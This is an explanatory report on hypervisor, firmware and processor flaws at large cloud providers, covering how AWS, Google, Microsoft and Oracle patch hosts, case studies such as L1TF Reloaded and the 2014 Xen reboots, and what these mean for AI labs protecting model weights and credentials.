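# Hypervisor vulnerabilities and patch dependence on cloud providers hosting AI workloads

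## Who patches the server under a rented AI cluster

A hypervisor is software that divides one physical server into isolated virtual machines. Cloud providers use it to rent a single server to several customers at once, and many AI labs train and run their models on servers rented from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle or smaller firms. The physical server and the provider's software on it are called the host, each virtual machine is a guest, and each customer is a tenant. People occasionally find flaws in the hypervisor, the processor, or the low-level software that starts the hardware. Tenants usually cannot access any of these, so the provider has to fix the flaws. The risks for an AI lab include theft of its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. What can the lab find out about how its provider patches these servers, and what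 can it change?

Providers divide the work with customers under what they call the shared-responsibility model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes a typical version, the *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS looks after everything "from the host operating system and virtualization layer down to the physical security" of its buildings. The customer looks after the guest operating system, "including updates and security patches", and the software that runs on it. AWS is therefore responsible for patching the host, but the model sets no deadline for doing so.

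### The layers of one server

The lowest layer is the processor's microcode, updatable instructions inside the chip that can change how it behaves. The chip maker writes the updates, and the provider normally loads them. The next layer is the main board's firmware, which the provider installs. One part, the BIOS, starts the hardware. Another runs on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets the provider restart or repair the server remotely. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, a control card on AWS's current servers checks the BIOS and the management controller's firmware before it lets the main processors start.

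Two firmware faults that NVIDIA found in its B200 GPUs interrupted customers' jobs. As a workaround, Google Cloud advised tenants to reset the GPUs at least once every 60 days.

The large clouds have also moved much of their networking and storage work from the main processor to cards with their own processors. AWS calls its cards Nitro Cards and can update their control firmware while customers' workloads keep running. The hypervisor runs on the main processor, where it allocates cores, memory and GPUs to the guests, and the provider updates it too. The lab maintains only the software that runs above the hypervisor, which includes the guest operating system, its drivers and the training code. Patching the guest's Linux kernel, however quickly, does not fix vulnerabilities in the hypervisor.

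### Four forms of rental

The boundary shifts with what the lab rents.

| Form of rental | Can another tenant share the host? | What the provider patches |
|---|---|---|
| Shared virtual machine | Yes | Microcode, firmware, network card, hypervisor |
| Virtual machine filling a whole host | No | Microcode, firmware, network card, hypervisor |
| Bare metal (the whole server, without the provider's hypervisor) | No, but earlier tenants may have used the same server | Network card and, as a rule, firmware |
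| Service run by the provider | Usually yes | Everything up to the guest operating system and the service's own software |

According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Dedicated Host instance capacity configurations*, a host with 48 physical cores has room for six virtual machines of a common mid-range size, at eight cores each. Six different companies could rent them, unless one customer has paid AWS to reserve the whole host.

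A virtual machine that fills the host has no neighbours, but its user still depends on the cloud provider to patch the hypervisor. Microsoft, for example, sells some sizes as "isolated" and guarantees, in *Virtual machine isolation in Azure*, that such a machine is the only one on its server, but it still runs on a hypervisor that Microsoft is responsible for patching.

Bare metal servers run without the provider's hypervisor. Google Cloud, in *Bare metal instances*, promises the tenant direct access to the processor and memory and sole use of the host, while Google continues to manage the physical server. Providers differ on whether tenants can change the firmware. AWS installs a security chip that stops the main processors from changing it, so the tenant has to wait for AWS to update it, whereas Oracle lets the tenant change it. The tenant depends less on the provider for microcode, because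 an operating system with direct control of a processor can ordinarily load newer microcode as it starts.

David Carne of Oracle describes a risk of renting out bare-metal servers in a post on the company's cloud security. In January 2019 the security firm Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from another provider, altered its management-controller firmware and returned it. When Eclypsium rented the same server again, the alteration was still there. A hostile customer could have left malware for the next one in the same way. Oracle therefore wipes the firmware between customers and installs known-good copies, and it installs newer versions at the same time. If Oracle updates firmware mainly between customers, a lab that keeps one server for a year may go that long without an update.

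In a service run by the provider, such as AWS's storage service S3, the customer sees only an address for sending requests. The provider also patches the operating system. The customer manages only its data, its encryption options and who can read what.

### Who shares a host with a training run

A large training job needs every GPU in a server and the fast links between them, and providers package their newest training hardware accordingly. AWS lists its B200 machines in a single size. Google Cloud sells B200s only in groups of eight and offers the newer GB300 only as bare metal. Microsoft sells one size of H200 machine, the ND96isr, with 96 virtual processors and 1,850 GB of memory. If the only size on sale takes up the whole server, a second tenant cannot share it.

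When a lab has a host to itself because of how the machines are sold, that does not necessarily mean the provider has promised it. Microsoft's *Azure virtual machine sizes naming conventions* defines the "i" in ND96isr as marking an isolated size, but Microsoft's list of isolated offerings includes no GPU machines. A lab that relies on being alone on a host would be safer getting that guarantee in writing.

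Preparing data for a training run, storing checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and checking who may log in don't require a server full of GPUs, so labs often use ordinary shared virtual machines or the provider's own services for these jobs. Small inference jobs, which run a finished model to answer requests, can also share a server with other customers. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Single GPU P5 instances are now generally available* (2025) introduced a machine with one H100 GPU, instead of the full-size version's eight, for customers running small and medium language models. Google rents out some GPUs, though not its training chips, in slices as small as an eighth. NVIDIA's *Performance Requirements* ranks the ways of dividing GPUs between tenants by security, and slices of one GPU that tenants use in turn rank last.

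### From the host to the weights

An attacker who cannot get into a lab's own software can try to steal its weights by renting a virtual machine on the same server and breaking out of it, which is called a guest-to-host escape. Felix Wilhelm, of Google's Project Zero security research team, built one in 2021 against KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel. Earlier public escapes from KVM systems had gone through the helper programs that imitate disks and network cards for a guest, which a provider can isolate. Wilhelm's went through KVM itself, which has no such isolation. Once an attacker's code runs in the host's kernel, he wrote, "the system is fully compromised". Each guest on a KVM host is a Linux process, and whoever controls the host can copy that process's memory, including any weights, encryption keys or passwords in it, unless the processor encrypts the guest's memory against the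 host. Wilhelm found the flaw about five months after it became exploitable, and he thought most real systems were not yet running an affected version.

An attacker on the same server may not need to escape its virtual machine, because tenants can share parts of a processor. Some processor flaws, called transient-execution flaws, leak data through traces left by instructions that the chip ran speculatively and then discarded. Other attacks time a shared cache, the fast memory close to the cores. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, two customers never use the same core at the same moment. On AWS's cheapest "burstable" machines they may use one core in turn, and the hypervisor clears the traces in between. Some machine sizes share the larger L3 cache with a neighbour.

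Leaks of this kind tend to be slow. At an assumed rate of 10 kilobytes a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take about three years, while copying a password or storage key would take less than a second. Passwords and keys are therefore probably the more likely target. This makes the login server very important even if it holds no weights, because it may hold the credentials that open the store where they are kept.

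An attacker could reach a customer's workload through the provider's control systems, which start, stop and update the hosts, without sharing a server with that customer. In older cloud designs, the hypervisor ran on the same server as software that could send commands to these systems. Carne points out that an attacker who escaped a virtual machine might therefore reach other customers' resources elsewhere. AWS and Oracle have since moved that software onto separate hardware. AWS (2026) also states that no person or system can log in to its Nitro hosts or read a customer's memory there.

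That stops an operator from logging in and looking around. It protects less against someone who takes over the update process, because AWS can replace the hypervisor while a guest is running, and a tampered-with hypervisor would control everything above it. To guard against this, AWS signs the code cryptographically and, according to its *Change management for the Nitro System*, has more than one person review every change. Both measures are sensible, but customers have to take them largely on trust.

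A training run that occupies entire hosts faces little risk from other tenants, and its main exposure through the host is to the provider's control systems. The shared machines that support the run are exposed to attacks from both, and a credential stolen from one of those machines may be enough to compromise the run.

### Live patch, live migration, reboot

A provider that has a fix must still install it on hosts that are running customers' workloads. A live patch changes the host's software without a reboot. Microsoft's Azure cloud has used one kind since 2017, which redirects each new call of a faulty function to a corrected copy, with no noticeable effect on guests. When a change is too big for this method, Microsoft replaces the whole hypervisor, as described in *Azure Host OS Update with Hypervisor Hot Restart* (Pulapaka, 2023). The new version starts beside the old one and copies its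 records of every guest. The old version then suspends all the guests and hands over control, and the guests resume after well under a second. Microsoft first used this method across its fleet against Retbleed, a transient-execution flaw.

Live patching generally cannot update board firmware that the hardware reads only at startup. It also cannot fix a flaw in the chip itself, but it can install software that works around the flaw, as Microsoft did with Retbleed.

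In a live migration, the provider moves a running virtual machine to a host that already has the fix. It copies the memory across while the virtual machine keeps working, then pauses the machine to copy the last part, usually for five seconds or less on Azure. The provider can then reboot the empty old host without interrupting customers. This helps with firmware that a live patch does not update, and Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* lists BIOS maintenance among its uses. But migration does not fix the old host, and it requires a patched host with spare capacity. It also does not work for bare metal or, on Google Cloud and Azure, for virtual machines with GPUs attached, so a provider usually cannot use it to empty the servers a lab cares about most.

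The remaining method is to reboot the server, which can update the hypervisor, board firmware and microcode together but stops the guest. Like the other methods, a reboot cannot change the silicon or patch the guest's own operating system. Some processor flaws also require a guest patch, which the lab must apply itself.

How a provider delivers a fix also determines how easily customers can tell that it has patched, and less disruptive methods are harder to detect. Microsoft tells Azure customers in advance about maintenance that needs a reboot and usually gives them about a month to start it themselves. It posts no notice in the customer's portal when it live-migrates a machine, although customers can query for these events if they know where to look. Customers do not notice a function-level live patch at all.

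### The exposure window

The exposure window runs from the time an attacker could know of a flaw until the provider fixes the last affected host. Its usual stages are:

1. Discovery: someone finds the flaw.
2. Notice: the finder, or the maker of the faulty part, tells the provider.
3. Fix ready: the provider has a repair that works on its own systems.
4. Rollout: the provider installs the repair, host by host.

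Public disclosure can come at different points in this order. Finders and makers often agree on an embargo, a period in which they tell only selected parties about a flaw. AWS, for instance, was one of the small group of companies that worked on Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, before the public heard of them. Embargoes are meant to let the largest providers patch before attackers learn what to look for, but everyone outside the group, including smaller providers and nearly all tenants, stays exposed without knowing it.

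Rollout takes time even when the provider hurries. A bad hypervisor patch could take down every guest on every host that receives it, so AWS releases changes in stages, and Azure applies no-reboot updates to one group of hosts at a time and stops if monitoring detects a problem. Rollout time, from the working fix to the last patched host, is the part of the window that a provider controls most directly.

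Cloud providers can learn of the same hypervisor flaw at different times. In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a flaw on day 0 and reports it to the hypervisor's developers, who set an embargo until day 60. During the embargo, they tell Provider A but not Provider B.

| Day | Provider A, told under embargo | Provider B, not told |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Receives notice | Knows nothing |
| 30 | Has a working fix and begins rollout | Knows nothing |
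| 55 | Patches its last host | Knows nothing |
| 60 (public disclosure) | Tells customers they need do nothing | Learns of the flaw |
| 62 | | Has a working fix and begins rollout |
| 83 | | Patches its last host |

Provider B's rollout takes 21 days, compared with 25 for Provider A. But counted from day 0, Provider B's exposure window is 83 days and Provider A's is 55, and the flaw is public for the last 23 days of Provider B's window. If the flaw had leaked on day 40, part of Provider A's fleet would also have been unpatched while attackers could read about it. Both windows may be longer than these counts, since someone else may have found the flaw before day 0 and kept quiet.

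A lab renting from provider A learns of the flaw five days after the last repair, too late to take precautions. With provider B, the lab knows for three weeks that some of its hosts may be vulnerable. It cannot patch them, but it can move its credentials and small inference jobs to hosts it shares with no other customer.

A lab can also increase its own risk by delaying updates. Azure customers who have a whole host to themselves can postpone disruptive updates for up to 35 days. If Provider A allowed the same delay, and a lab in the middle of a training run used all 35 days starting on day 30, its hosts would stay unpatched until day 65, five days after the flaw became public. Microsoft shortens the usual period for urgent maintenance, but a provider under embargo may be unable to tell customers why an update is urgent.

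## How the large clouds build their hypervisors, and which flaws got through

A malicious guest can attack only the parts of a host that respond to it: the hypervisor, the software that imitates disks and network cards, and the processor. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have each tried to shrink those parts or move them onto separate hardware. Their designs differ, and in at least one case the difference determined whether an attack reached customers' data.

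### Amazon: from Xen to Nitro

AWS first built its cloud on Xen, an open-source hypervisor that relies on a privileged guest called Dom0, which ran the device software on the same processor as the customers' guests. AWS moved this device work onto separate cards in stages, finishing with the C5 machines in 2017, according to its *The Nitro System journey*. It also replaced Xen on the main processor with a stripped-down hypervisor based on KVM. Every machine type that AWS has launched since the start of 2018 uses this design, according to AWS (2024), although some older Xen types were still in service at that time.

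The Nitro hypervisor runs commands sent by the main card and has no network software, device drivers or login shell. A hardware standard called SR-IOV lets one physical Nitro Card appear as many devices, and a guest uses some of these as its network card and disks. Data passes between the guest and the card without going through the hypervisor. The card also encrypts stored data, and the keys exist in readable form only in the card's memory.

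An attacker would therefore need a flaw in a fairly small hypervisor, and even then would have no network connection. The cards send commands to the hypervisor and accept none from it, and AWS says that any attempt by the hypervisor to contact them raises an alarm. Reaching customers on other hosts would probably take a second flaw, in a card. AWS has proved mathematically that the main card's code for reading control messages from the network has no memory errors. But the cards also handle every packet and disk request that guests send, and the proof doesn't cover that code.

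Other guests on the same host have less protection. The hypervisor normally controls the tables that determine which memory each guest can use. AWS keeps guests' memory out of the hypervisor's own address space (the memory it can read directly), but an attacker running code inside the hypervisor could presumably change the tables.

### A component with a proof

AWS's newest change, the Nitro Isolation Engine, addresses that weakness. It is a small program that sits beneath the hypervisor and takes over the memory tables. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced it, and AWS released it in June 2026. The hypervisor still controls which guests to create and where to run them, but only the engine can carry out operations that touch a guest. An attacker who took over the hypervisor would still have to get past the engine.

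AWS's engineers wrote an exact description of what EC2's isolation engine should do and proved that the code matches it. They checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The models and proofs run to 330,000 lines, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. To prove confidentiality, the engineers considered two server states that look identical to an observer but differ in some guest's private data. If the two still look identical after every permitted step, the observer has learned nothing about that data.

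Academics had already shown that this approach could work. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) split KVM into a small core and a set of services the core does not trust, so they could prove the whole hypervisor secure by checking only the core.

Chong, Dockins and colleagues report that the AWS proof covers the main operations for managing guests, but not yet the management of PCI devices, which include GPUs and network cards. The proof also assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly, as Saidi acknowledges in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. Transient-execution flaws are hardware faults, so the proof cannot rule them out.

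AWS offers the engine only on machines with its Graviton5 processor, the first of which were general-purpose and had no GPUs. A lab could run its login server on one, but the engine would not protect a GPU cluster that uses other processors. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, which would give customers better evidence than AWS's own account.

### Google: KVM with its own device software

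KVM manages processors and memory, and leaves most devices to a helper program for each guest. Many KVM systems use the helper program QEMU, which supports a wide range of processors and devices and has had many security flaws. Google Cloud wrote its own replacement for QEMU. Open Source For You's *Google's KVM hypervisor uses multiple security and isolation layers* describes the replacement as supporting one processor architecture and relatively few devices. Google also removed parts of KVM that it did not need, such as an old mouse driver. On newer machines, it has moved much of the networking and storage work to separate hardware, under the name Titanium.

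An attacker who found a flaw in Google's device program would control one process on the host and would need another flaw to reach the kernel. A flaw in KVM itself would make that second flaw unnecessary. Until 2025 it would also have exposed every guest's memory, because Google's host kernel had access to all of the server's physical memory. AWS had already closed off this access to guests' memory.

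### Microsoft and Oracle

Microsoft's Azure runs on Hyper-V, which has a small hypervisor at the bottom and a privileged copy of Windows, called the root partition, above it. Much like Dom0 in Xen, the root partition holds drivers and device software, and guests send it requests through shared memory. An attacker could look for a flaw in the hypervisor or in the root partition, which contains far more code. Microsoft has been moving networking and storage work from the root partition to a set of cards called Azure Boost. Guests on many Azure machines can also use part of the network card directly.

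Oracle builds on KVM, as Google and AWS do. Like AWS, it uses separate network hardware, which helps protect customers on other hosts but not those on the same host.

### Two escapes published in 2021

Wilhelm's KVM escape used a flaw listed as CVE-2021-29657 in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Wilhelm knew of no earlier public KVM escape that did not rely on device software such as QEMU.

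The flaw was in KVM's support for nested virtualization on AMD processors, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. The guest describes its inner machine in a block of memory, which KVM has to check before using. KVM checked the block and then copied it, so a guest with two cores could change the contents in between. KVM's record of which machine it was running could then be wrong, and KVM could free memory that still held the guest's permissions for certain processor registers. When the host reused that memory, the guest could gain access to the host's registers. Wilhelm needed several more weeks to turn that access into full control.

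The older mistake became exploitable in October 2020, when KVM's developers, as part of routine maintenance, changed the code to allocate memory for nested virtualization only when a guest needed it. They fixed the flaw at the end of March 2021. Wilhelm also argued that big providers write their own device software but probably leave KVM mostly unchanged, so a flaw in the public version would tend to exist in theirs too. The 2025 research on AWS and Google supported his argument, and researchers have found more KVM escapes in 2026.

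Hyper-V had a serious flaw in the same year. Researchers from the security firms Guardicore and SafeBreach found that Hyper-V's virtual network switch, which ran in the root partition's kernel, did not properly check some requests from guests. A guest could crash the host and, in some circumstances, might run code on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2021-28476, in May 2021. The switch was a large piece of shared networking code on the main processor, the kind of code AWS had moved to its cards.

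### An old processor flaw returns

In January 2018, researchers discovered L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), a transient-execution flaw in older Intel processors. Each core has a small, fast L1 cache for recently used data. When a program uses an address marked as invalid, the processor should stop, but an affected chip briefly continues with whatever the L1 cache holds for that address. A guest can mark its own addresses as invalid, so it can target any location in the host's memory and pick up traces of the data there while that data is in the L1 cache of the guest's core.

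The only complete software fix was to turn off a feature that speeds up guests' use of memory, which would have reduced performance too much. Providers instead tried to keep the cache free of sensitive data. They cleared it at certain points before a guest resumed and stopped different customers from using one core at the same time. AWS's *L1 Terminal Fault Speculative Execution Issue* (2018) reported to customers on 16 August that all AWS hosts had new protections.

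This left a small gap. A core can run two streams of instructions at once, so the hypervisor may be running one while the guest runs the other, and both share the L1 cache. The Linux documentation called it "debatable" whether anyone could exploit this in practice.

In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues presented an attack named L1TF Reloaded. It makes the hypervisor load another guest's data into the cache by exploiting a common type of code, which checks that an index is within the length of a list before reading that entry. The processor may guess that the check will succeed and read far beyond the list. This was harmless on its own because the guest could not see what the processor had read, but L1TF let the guest see it. Google had searched KVM for code of this type in 2020 and removed what it found, but missed this instance.

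The researchers rented whole hosts from the normal fleets of AWS (C5 machines) and Google (N1 machines), with the companies' permission but without inside information, and attacked only their own virtual machines. They tried to steal the private key of a web server running in a neighbouring guest. They also used their own server running standard Linux.

| | Standard Linux | Google N1 | AWS C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
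| Accuracy at about 1 byte per second | About 95% | About 50% | About 95% |
| Found other guests on the host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Listed programs inside another guest | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copied the web server's key | Yes | Yes | No |

On Google's hosts, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the whole key, taking 14.2 hours on average. Most of that time went to finding a starting point in memory, which took from half an hour to three days. When the researchers filled a host with other guests running heavy workloads, all ten attempts succeeded, taking 15.2 hours on average.

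Copying a terabyte of model weights at one byte per second would take more than 30,000 years, so the danger is again to keys and passwords. The web server's key was only 256 bytes long. Current GPU servers generally use newer processors without this flaw.

Google had an extra, undisclosed defence that roughly halved the accuracy of the readings. It did not stop the attack, because the researchers' program checked its results as it ran and backtracked when something looked wrong. AWS's hosts gave much clearer readings, but the hypervisor could not reach the other guests' memory, so it could not load their data into the cache.

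AWS had claimed in its design paper that Nitro had "natural immunity" to L1TF for this reason. When the attack became public, Saidi told customers in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that their guests' data was not at risk. The test supports AWS's claim about the memory that the researchers tried to read. But the attack did read the host's own data, which could help someone exploit a different flaw. The researchers also did not check whether traces of guests' data remained elsewhere, such as in the buffers that hold data moving to and from devices. In *Vulnerability Disclosure Report*, Hertogh, Raymakers and colleagues (2025) asked Amazon to publish the details of its defence, since customers' safety depended on them.

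The researchers sent that report to both companies on 7 May 2025 and went public in August. AWS and Google installed a fix for the faulty code. Google also added address space isolation, under which the hypervisor normally works with a map of memory that leaves out sensitive data and switches to the full map only when necessary. Weisse, Shahid and colleagues, all from Google, had presented this defence against such attacks in *Address Space Isolation* at the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of Linux developers. They listed the host's own credentials among the things an attacker could steal. Google paid the researchers more than $150,000.

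Neither company's monitoring detected the attack during months of testing, although Google had been running systems to detect some L1TF attacks since 2018. Customers therefore could not have learned of it from their provider's alarms. They did have some control over their exposure, because both companies publish which processors each machine type may use. Hertogh and colleagues found that four of AWS's ten Intel-based general-purpose types, and four of Google's 20, might run on affected chips. A lab that kept its credentials off those types, or rented a whole host, would have been safe from this attack even without knowing about it.

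### Flaws in device software

Later in 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, a transient-execution attack on the program that imitates devices for a guest. Processors predict what a program will do next from what they have recently run. On many AMD chips and some older Intel ones, a guest could influence the processor's predictions for the device program and so read parts of that program's memory, which can include the keys to an encrypted disk. The researchers demonstrated the attack on KVM with QEMU, which is weak evidence about Google's own device program and weaker evidence about Nitro, where cards do most of the device program's work. Linux's developers responded by changing the kernel to clear the processor's stored predictions before the device program runs.

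A 2026 flaw in Cloud Hypervisor, which despite its name is device software comparable to QEMU, let a guest read files from the host without any fault in the processor. The guest could alter the start of its own virtual disk so that the software mistook it for a different format, one that can point to another file. At the next restart, which the guest could trigger, the software would follow the pointer and give the guest that file from the host. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27211* (2026) lists versions 34.0 to 50.0 as affected and 50.1 as fixed. The attack could reach only files that the Cloud Hypervisor process had permission to read, and it required a disk that the guest could write to or that came from an untrusted source.

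Cloud Hypervisor is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Wilhelm predicted in 2021 that Rust would remove most of the flaws common in older device software but leave logic errors. This flaw was a logic error, because the software trusted the guest's report of what kind of disk it had. The public entry doesn't list the cloud providers that run Cloud Hypervisor, so a tenant would have to ask its own provider whether it was affected.

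### Why the counts are hard to compare

Nitro may be the safest of these systems, but its short public record of flaws is poor evidence of that, because outsiders can neither read its code nor run it on their own computers. They can read KVM's public code and run Hyper-V themselves. Google's device program and its changes to KVM are also private.

In 2017 Google said that its team had found and fixed nine flaws in KVM, while the open-source community had found none that affected Google's cloud in that time. Google's team was clearly looking hard, but its nine discoveries also suggest that the code had plenty of flaws to find. The community may have found none only because few people outside Google were searching.

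The rules for publishing flaws also differ. Microsoft sells Hyper-V to customers who install it themselves, so it has to tell them when to update. AWS runs Nitro only on its own servers and updates it live, so it could fix a flaw everywhere without customers having to act, and the flaw might never get a CVE number. CVE counts can also overstate the risk, because a published flaw in Hyper-V or KVM may not affect Azure or Google if the provider has removed or changed the code in question.

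A flaw's severity rating can depend on who rates it. The software platform GitHub gave the Cloud Hypervisor flaw 9.1 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 10, using an older version of the same scoring system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its technical impact as only "partial".

The number of known flaws also depends on how much access providers give researchers. L1TF Reloaded counts against Google partly because Google allowed the tests, supplied free computing time and paid for the result. Hertogh and colleagues warned against concluding that Google's or Amazon's security was poor, and thought that providers with closed security policies probably put their customers at greater risk. They have an interest in saying so because their research depends on such access, but the point is reasonable, since a provider that forbids this sort of testing will have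 fewer published flaws.

The providers reply that customers should judge the design. AWS argues that a hypervisor without network software or drivers avoids whole classes of bugs. Google makes a similar argument about the parts it removed from KVM. LWN reported that Andrew Honig, who worked on KVM security at Google, told a 2014 conference that only a small amount of KVM's code handles input from guests. This is a good reason to expect fewer flaws, but it is little help in judging how much damage the remaining ones can do. KVM's guest-facing code runs in the same address space as the rest of the Linux kernel, so one mistake there can expose the whole host.

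L1TF Reloaded comes closest to a direct comparison of Google's and AWS's hypervisors. Both contained the same few lines of faulty code, so a count of flaws would give each provider one. The attacker got a customer's private key on Google's cloud but none of the other guests' data on AWS, because AWS had decided years earlier to keep guests' memory out of the hypervisor's reach.

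## The Xen reboots of 2014 and 2015

Before AWS moved to Nitro, it ran on Xen, as did its competitors Rackspace, Linode and IBM's SoftLayer. A serious Xen flaw could therefore force several clouds to reboot customers' machines in the same week. This problem first drew wide attention in September 2014, and the providers handled it quite differently.

### The flaw

The Xen Project, the open-source group that develops Xen, numbered the flaw XSA-108, and it is also known as CVE-2014-7188. The flaw was in Xen's emulation of the interrupt controller, the part of a processor that alerts a core when a device needs attention. A guest communicates with the controller through registers, which are small numbered storage slots. The controller's range covers 256 registers, which Xen kept in a single page of memory, but Xen's code accepted requests for 1,024. According to the Xen Project's *Improper MSR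 range used for x2APIC emulation* (2014), writing to the extra registers did nothing, but reading them returned whatever was in memory beyond the page.

A guest could crash the host this way or read up to 3 KiB of memory, which might belong to the hypervisor or another customer. The attacker could not choose what that memory contained. The Xen Project's *XSA-108* states that the attack required elevated privileges inside the guest, but cloud customers normally have these because they fully control their own virtual machines.

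Only HVM guests, which use the processor's virtualization features, could carry out the attack. A provider could therefore have avoided the flaw by running only paravirtual guests, whose operating systems cooperate with Xen. A customer that switched only its own machines to paravirtual mode would still have been exposed, because the attack would come from another customer's machine on the same host.

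### From private notice to publication

Jan Beulich of the Linux company SUSE found the flaw. On 19 September, Matousek (2014) recorded in *CVE-2014-7188 kernel* that the Xen Project had told Red Hat, another Linux company, about it. The flaw was due to be made public at noon on 1 October, 12 days later.

Amazon began notifying customers on 24 September and rebooting hosts at 02:00 UTC on the 26th, according to AWSInsider's *AWS To Fix Xen Bug with Reboot* (2014). Rackspace did not have a tested patch until the evening of 26 September, about a day after Amazon had started installing its own.

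That was a Friday. Rackspace chose to start the reboots over the weekend with little warning, because waiting until Monday would have left too little time to stagger them before publication. Clift (2014) forwarded the notice that Rackspace emailed at 11:22 that night, Texas time, in *All Rackspace servers getting rebooted on Sunday*. The first reboots were due at 6 a.m. on Sunday, less than 31 hours later.

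| | Amazon | Rackspace | SoftLayer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice to customers | 24 September | Late on 26 September | 28 September |
| Reboots | 26–30 September | 28–30 September | From 1 October |
| Finished before publication? | Yes | Yes | No |

Amazon rebooted less than 10% of its EC2 fleet. It did not reboot two regions or availability zones (separate groups of data centres) at the same time, so a customer with copies of its service in two zones could keep it running. Rackspace's maintenance affected about a quarter of its 200,000 customers, some of whom complained of outages lasting several hours. Its chief executive, Taylor Rhodes, apologised for slow reboots and unclear notices in a letter quoted in Nicastro's *Rackspace CEO*.

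SoftLayer began rebooting three hours after the flaw became public, and DCD reported criticism of the delay. SoftLayer may have had little choice, because it joined the early-notice list on 29 September, according to the Xen Project's records, and so may have had the patch for only two days. Some members of the list believed that the rules barred them from installing the fix before publication, and SoftLayer may have believed this too.

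### The dispute over naming Xen

On 25 September, Barr wrote in *EC2 Maintenance Update* that Amazon had to finish the maintenance before a Xen security announcement on 1 October. He gave no details of the flaw. Once the details were public, he explained in *EC2 Maintenance Update II* that AWS had been "obligated" to keep them confidential.

In its notice, Rackspace mentioned only an "issue" and said it was withholding details to protect customers. In his letter, Rhodes complained that "another major cloud provider" had put everyone on the affected versions at greater risk by blaming Xen for its reboots. Burt (2014), in *Rackspace Joined Amazon in Patching, Rebooting Cloud Servers*, took this as a criticism of AWS.

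The Xen Project's rules let members tell their users that an issue existed and give its Xen Security Advisory (XSA) number and planned publication date, but giving the number revealed that the issue involved Xen. In *Security policy ambiguities* (2014), a review of the episode, the project's security team said it had not objected when providers asked to send reboot notices. Barr's post also reached people who were not Amazon users, a situation the rules did not clearly cover.

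Attackers probably learned little from Barr's post. The Xen Project's website already listed XSA-108 as under embargo until 1 October. Before the post appeared, Loden (2014), in *AWS EC2 us-west-2 reboot*, told a network operators' mailing list of a rumour that XSA-108 was the cause. Rackspace did not give a cause, but Clift guessed Xen when he forwarded the notice.

Once Xen was named, attackers knew which program to study, and anyone can read its code. But it would have been hard to find one wrong number in that code within six days with no hint of where to look. Rhodes said Rackspace knew of no stolen data, which is only mild reassurance because a guest reading a few kilobytes might leave no trace.

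Customers also gained little. They could rule out Shellshock, a flaw in the Bash command shell that became public the same week, and they knew when to expect an explanation, but they could not avoid the reboot. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon forced to reboot its EC2 instances to fix Xen bug* (2014) reported that Amazon had told customers that stopping or relaunching their machines would not help. Even so, Amazon's choice looks better than Rackspace's, because it gave customers some explanation at little extra risk.

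### Who gets early notice

The Xen Project sends advisories and patches to a "pre-disclosure list" before publishing them. In 2012 a hosting company generally had to have about 300,000 guests to qualify for the list. In *Security vulnerability process, and CVE-2012-0217*, Jackson (2012) mentions a cloud provider that appeared too small. The project later opened the list to public hosting providers of any size and to companies that sell or distribute Xen (Xen Project, *Security vulnerability disclosure process accepted*, 2013).

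Many eligible companies apparently did not apply to join Xen's predisclosure list until the 2014 reboots made the news. Between 26 and 30 September, 24 organisations joined, including Alibaba on the last day. The security team had to search applicants' websites during the embargo to check that they used Xen. Each new member could start protecting its customers, but also increased the risk that the details would leak.

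Members also disagreed about whether they could install the fix on customers' hosts before publication. Some thought the rules forbade it and resented those who went ahead. Ian Jackson, a Xen developer, wrote that everyone had acted in good faith and apologised for his part in the unclear wording.

In February 2015 the project changed the rules (Xen Project, 2015). Each advisory would now state whether members could install the fix early. Members could share fixes with one another's security teams, and companies that wanted to join had to apply on a public mailing list.

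The Xen Project's current *Security policy*, dated January 2026, retains these changes. The team usually plans to spend one working week preparing an advisory, then wait two working weeks between notifying members and publishing it. It normally lets members install the patch during that wait, unless a patched host would behave differently in a way that could reveal the flaw. It sometimes withholds permission, and at least one Xen Project advisory allowed installation only after the embargo. In such cases, even providers notified in advance can't start patching until attackers can read about the flaw.

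The January 2026 version also changed who controls the publication date. In 2012 a list member had pressed for more time on another flaw, even going to the finder's employer, and publication slipped from 1 May to 12 June. Some members had been ready for the original date and had to hold back their fixes. The security team now controls any late change to the date, as Beulich proposed in *embargo control and crediting of discoverer*, so that members cannot pressure the finder.

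The policy for joining the list does not mention tenants, but it admits "large-scale" organisations that use Xen, with 300,000 guests as a rule of thumb. An AI lab renting 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU machines would have 12,500 guests, far below that figure even if rented guests counted. The games company Zynga is on the list, but the list does not show why it qualified. A tenant on the list would have about two weeks to move credentials off shared machines, but it could not patch its provider's hosts. Before publication, a tenant outside the list can learn from its provider only that a flaw exists, its number, its publication date, and that any reboot is for security.

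### March 2015: updates without reboots

The next large round of Xen flaws became public on 10 March 2015. The most serious, described in the Xen Project's *Hypervisor memory corruption due to x86 emulator flaw* (2015), let a guest corrupt the hypervisor's memory, which is generally more dangerous than reading a few kilobytes of it. Kaigorodov (2015) logged it at Red Hat 13 days before it became public, in *CVE-2015-2151 xen*. The Xen Project's *advisory 121*, published separately on 5 March, covers a flaw that could leak other guests' data.

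Amazon at first expected to reboot some older hosts, affecting less than 10% of EC2 machines. It had built a way to update most of its fleet without rebooting but had not enabled it on the older hardware, according to The Register's *New Xen vuln triggers Amazon, Rackspace reboot panic redux* (2015).

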